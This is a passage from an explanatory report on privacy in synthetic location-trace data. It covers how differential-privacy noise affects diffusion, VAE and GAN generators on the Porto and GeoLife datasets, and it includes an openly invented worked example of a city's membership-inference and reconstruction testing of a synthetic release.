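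The error here is the distance between the synthetic locations as a whole and the real ones. On Porto, adding noise for privacy roughly doubled this error for a diffusion model and a VAE that received details of real trips, such as the starting cell and average speed. The error rose eightfold for a VAE without those details. The GAN did about as well with noise as without, but it was poor even without noise. Maps of the synthetic Porto data generated with noise still showed the general distribution of traffic but lost details such as the road network. The results on GeoLife, which is less than a twentieth the size of Porto, were largely unusable. Even at ε = 50, the diffusion model's error on GeoLife was 2.5 times its error without noise.

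Adding noise for privacy also changed which model was best. On Porto, the diffusion model did best without noise and the GAN did best with it, so an owner who chooses a generator first and adds privacy later may choose the wrong one. Training with noise took five to ten times as long, with the diffusion model's time rising from about 6 hours to 54. Buchholz and colleagues could do only five runs per setting, so small differences between models mean little.

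Protecting a whole person would increase the error more than these figures suggest, because the guarantee covers one trace at a time. GeoLife's traces come from at most 182 people, so the average person contributed at least 300 to the training data. By the rule for people with many traces, that person's ε would be about 3,000, which gives no protection. The models whose error only doubled also received the trip details without noise, so those details could leak. When Buchholz and colleagues protected both the training traces and the trip details, most models became unsuitable for practical use.

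### Using guarantees and attacks together

Attacks can show that a guarantee is false, but not that it holds. For example, an attacker could find the error with district pairs by checking whether the pair from Harbour to the airport ever appears without the man's record.

Whether the privacy limit set by ε or the attacks are more informative depends on the value of ε. At ε = 0.5, the limit is so tight that attacks serve mainly to check the implementation. At ε = 10, as with the Israeli birth table, the limit is so loose that only attacks can give an idea of the actual risk.

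A guarantee also covers people whom testers can't assess, such as members of very small groups. The looser version with δ permits a small probability of failure, and Zhao and colleagues caution that this failure can fall on the rare records that most need protection.

### A model report for a fictional city

Suppose the transport department of Lindhaven, an invented city, wants to publish synthetic travel data based on a phone app. Its report (all numbers are invented) begins with the set-up:

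| Item | What the department reports |
| --- | --- |
| Data | Four weeks of half-hourly positions from 60,000 app users, in 500 m cells |
| Generator | A diffusion model that starts from noise, without differential privacy |
| Attacker | Anyone, since the release is public. They know the algorithm and have traces from 10,000 other users. For membership inference they also have the target's four weeks, and for reconstruction the target's home, workplace and two other stops |
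| Unit | Everything one person contributed |
| Split | By household: 40,000 members, 10,000 holdout, 10,000 auxiliary |
| Check on the attacks | They found all 20 real traces planted in a test copy of the release |
| Fidelity | Daytime flows between districts are 6% off on average, against 4% between two real samples. Night-time flows are 30% too low |

The department tried six membership attacks on half of the members and holdout, then tested the best one on the other half:

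| Test | Members | Holdout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged at 1% FPR | 320 of 20,000 (1.6%) | 50 of 5,000 (1%) |
| Flagged at the strictest threshold | 24 of 20,000 | 0 of 5,000 |
| Night workers flagged at 1% FPR | 48 of 1,200 (4%) | 3 of 300 (1%) |
| Island residents | Not assessed (120 people) | Not assessed (30 people) |
| Hidden stops reconstructed | 31% | 30% |

A mobility model built from the auxiliary traces finds 28% of the hidden stops without the release, so the average member loses very little privacy. The pooled leak is 0.6% and the night workers' leak is 3%, both within a 5% tolerance. An automatic gate that checked only these figures would pass the release, but stricter gates can block safe data, as Tapre found with three versions.

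All 24 people above the strictest threshold are members. If the attack were guessing, about five of them would come from the holdout, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 200. The department therefore fits the generator ten times with these people's records and ten times without them. Attackers reconstruct 68% of their hidden stops when the records are included and 31% when they are not. Including the records exposes more of where these people went, so the release fails No Inference and the department can't call it anonymous.

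Deleting the 24 people and refitting the model might expose others, so the department would have to repeat every test. It could instead publish only counts of trips between districts, with a guarantee that covers all four weeks of each person's data. Counts need far less noise than whole traces. Or it could let transport researchers use the synthetic traces on its own secure servers, while still treating them as personal data.

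If it chooses the secure servers, it can tell the researchers that the best of six attacks flagged 1.6% of members and 1% of other people, and identified 24 members without a false alarm. It should add that it didn't assess the island residents or test linkage, that the data carry no formal guarantee, and that nobody should use them to plan night buses.
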